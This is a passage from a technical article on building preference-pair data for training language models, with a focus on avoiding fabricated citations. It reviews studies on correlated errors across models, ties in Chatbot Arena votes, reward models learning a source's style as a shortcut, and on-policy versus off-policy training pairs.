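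Base rates explain why a lower correlation changed so little. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them even if their errors were independent. Only the overlap beyond that depends on correlation. For a fairer comparison, Gorbett and colleagues also looked only at families with more than one model. With the first kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the overlap due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the overlap expected by chance rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

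By these figures, pairing models from different families would raise the share of mixed pairs in preference data only from about 23% to 24%. Using a second model at all may matter much more. In Simhi and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, at most about 3% of pairs from the same small model were mixed. If two models each got 30% of the questions wrong and their errors had a correlation of 0.36, 27% of pairs would be mixed. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would raise that to 31%. These correlations come from a different task, so this is only an illustration.

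How often different models invent the same name depends on what kind of thing they are naming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected nearly 200,000 coding answers from five recent models and found 104 nonexistent software packages that all five named. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that 55% of invented modules in the Rust programming language came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. Some false names are apparently such obvious guesses that several models produce them.

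Invented papers may overlap less. When the biomedical study gave models 50 passages linked to fabricated references already in the literature, models that fabricated a reference usually made up a different one from the one in the literature. That test didn't compare the models with each other, but it suggests that two models answering the nap question would often cite different nonexistent papers. Both answers would still have the same flaw, so the developer needs a model that doesn't invent a paper.

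### Ties between related models

Another drawback of pairing a model with a close relative is that users call more ties. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Users called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, 43% between different sizes from one generation, and 35% between unrelated models. Related models still tied more often than unrelated ones when the gaps in their ratings were similar.

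When users did pick a winner, they favored the stronger of two related models more consistently than the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. For two versions of a model, the results were as lopsided as would be expected if the gap between their scores were 37% larger. For instance, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large according to the scores, but it won 65% of the votes that had a winner. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern.

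Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to how few details differ between near-copies. Users call a tie if neither version is better on those details, and if one is better, nothing else distracts them from it. A developer who pairs a new checkpoint with an old one will therefore probably get more ties but clearer labels about whatever changed between the two. The ties don't show whether the two answers were equally good or shared a flaw.

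Two answers from the same model are even more alike. The researchers suggest that a single Bradley–Terry scale may therefore fit badly when a reward model trains on both same-model and cross-model pairs, but they can't test this with their data.

### Learning the source instead of the flaw

Answers from different models also differ in ways unrelated to the flaw. If one source usually wins, a reward model can learn to recognize its style.

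Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong this shortcut is when the preferred answer always comes from one model and the rejected answer from another. The chance of guessing the label from one stylistic feature is

1/2 + 1/2 × |difference between the two models' rates of using it|.

If the preferred model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, headings alone predict the label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken the pattern.

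For some pairs of models, the shortcut was almost unavoidable. Using only formatting features of grade-school mathematics answers, a simple classifier separated preferred from rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. Training on pairs from just two models, labeled by model size, lowered OLMo 2 1B's average score by a mean of 0.1 points, while training on answers from many models, ranked by a judge, raised it by 4.8 points.

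This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result, in which pairs from two Qwen models matched the Tülu 3 data. The two studies trained different models on different prompts, so both results may be right. Curci and colleagues didn't change the style of the answers and retrain, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results. But drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, gave better average scores than two-model pairs for three of the four models they trained. The scores were still worse than those from the judged data.

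A careful judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the model being trained invents papers in 90% of its answers and never uses headings, while another company's model invents papers in 10% and always uses headings. When only one answer in a pair contains invented papers, the judge prefers the other answer. Otherwise it chooses at random. If the flaws occur independently, invented papers predict the label 91% of the time, and headings predict it 90% of the time. The large difference in flaw rates produces many pairs in which only one answer has the flaw, but it also makes the source a good predictor of the label.

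Developers can weaken the shortcut by including pairs in which the usually honest source is the one that invents a paper. They could also have one model reformat both answers without changing the claims or citations. Training a classifier on formatting alone, as Curci and colleagues did, would show how much of the shortcut remains.

The problem may be worse for safety training. Wang and colleagues trained six models on 10,000 safety prompts, using candidates from different sources. Models trained on their own answers, with a reward model choosing the best and worst, were jailbroken least often. Pairs drawn from a pool of several models' answers worked less well, and always preferring a stronger model's answer to the trained model's own worked worst. The source made little difference on general benchmarks.

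When the preferred answer always came from GPT-4o, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the models had found an easy way to tell the sources apart. But training on a model's own answers can work only if some of them are safe, and the experiment doesn't show what to do when all of them share the flaw.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

*On-policy* pairs contain answers sampled from the current model, while *off-policy* pairs contain answers from other sources, including older versions of the model. Off-policy answers can include things the model never writes, but they may also teach it about differences between answers it would never give.

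*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy answers, using the same reward model to label all the pairs. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO.

| Training pairs | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
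| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |

On-policy pairs improved Llama 3 three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but they improved Zephyr less than half as much and made Phi-2 slightly worse. After its off-policy round, however, Zephyr gained more from its own answers, reaching 33.3% with an on-policy round and 23.8% with a second off-policy round. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from varied answers early in preference training and from its own answers later.

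*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep sampling from the updated model. Under the paper's assumptions, each round of training makes good answers more common in the next round's samples, so the next comparisons are more informative. Methods that sample only from the original model can need far more data.

This suggests using outside answers to introduce the missing behavior and then switching to the model's own. Suppose 1% of the model's answers say "I don't know of any nap study" and the rest fabricate one. Only about 2% of its own pairs will be mixed, with one honest answer and one fabricated. If a round of training on outside honest answers raises the 1% to 10%, about 18% of its new pairs will be mixed, and both answers in each pair will come from the model.
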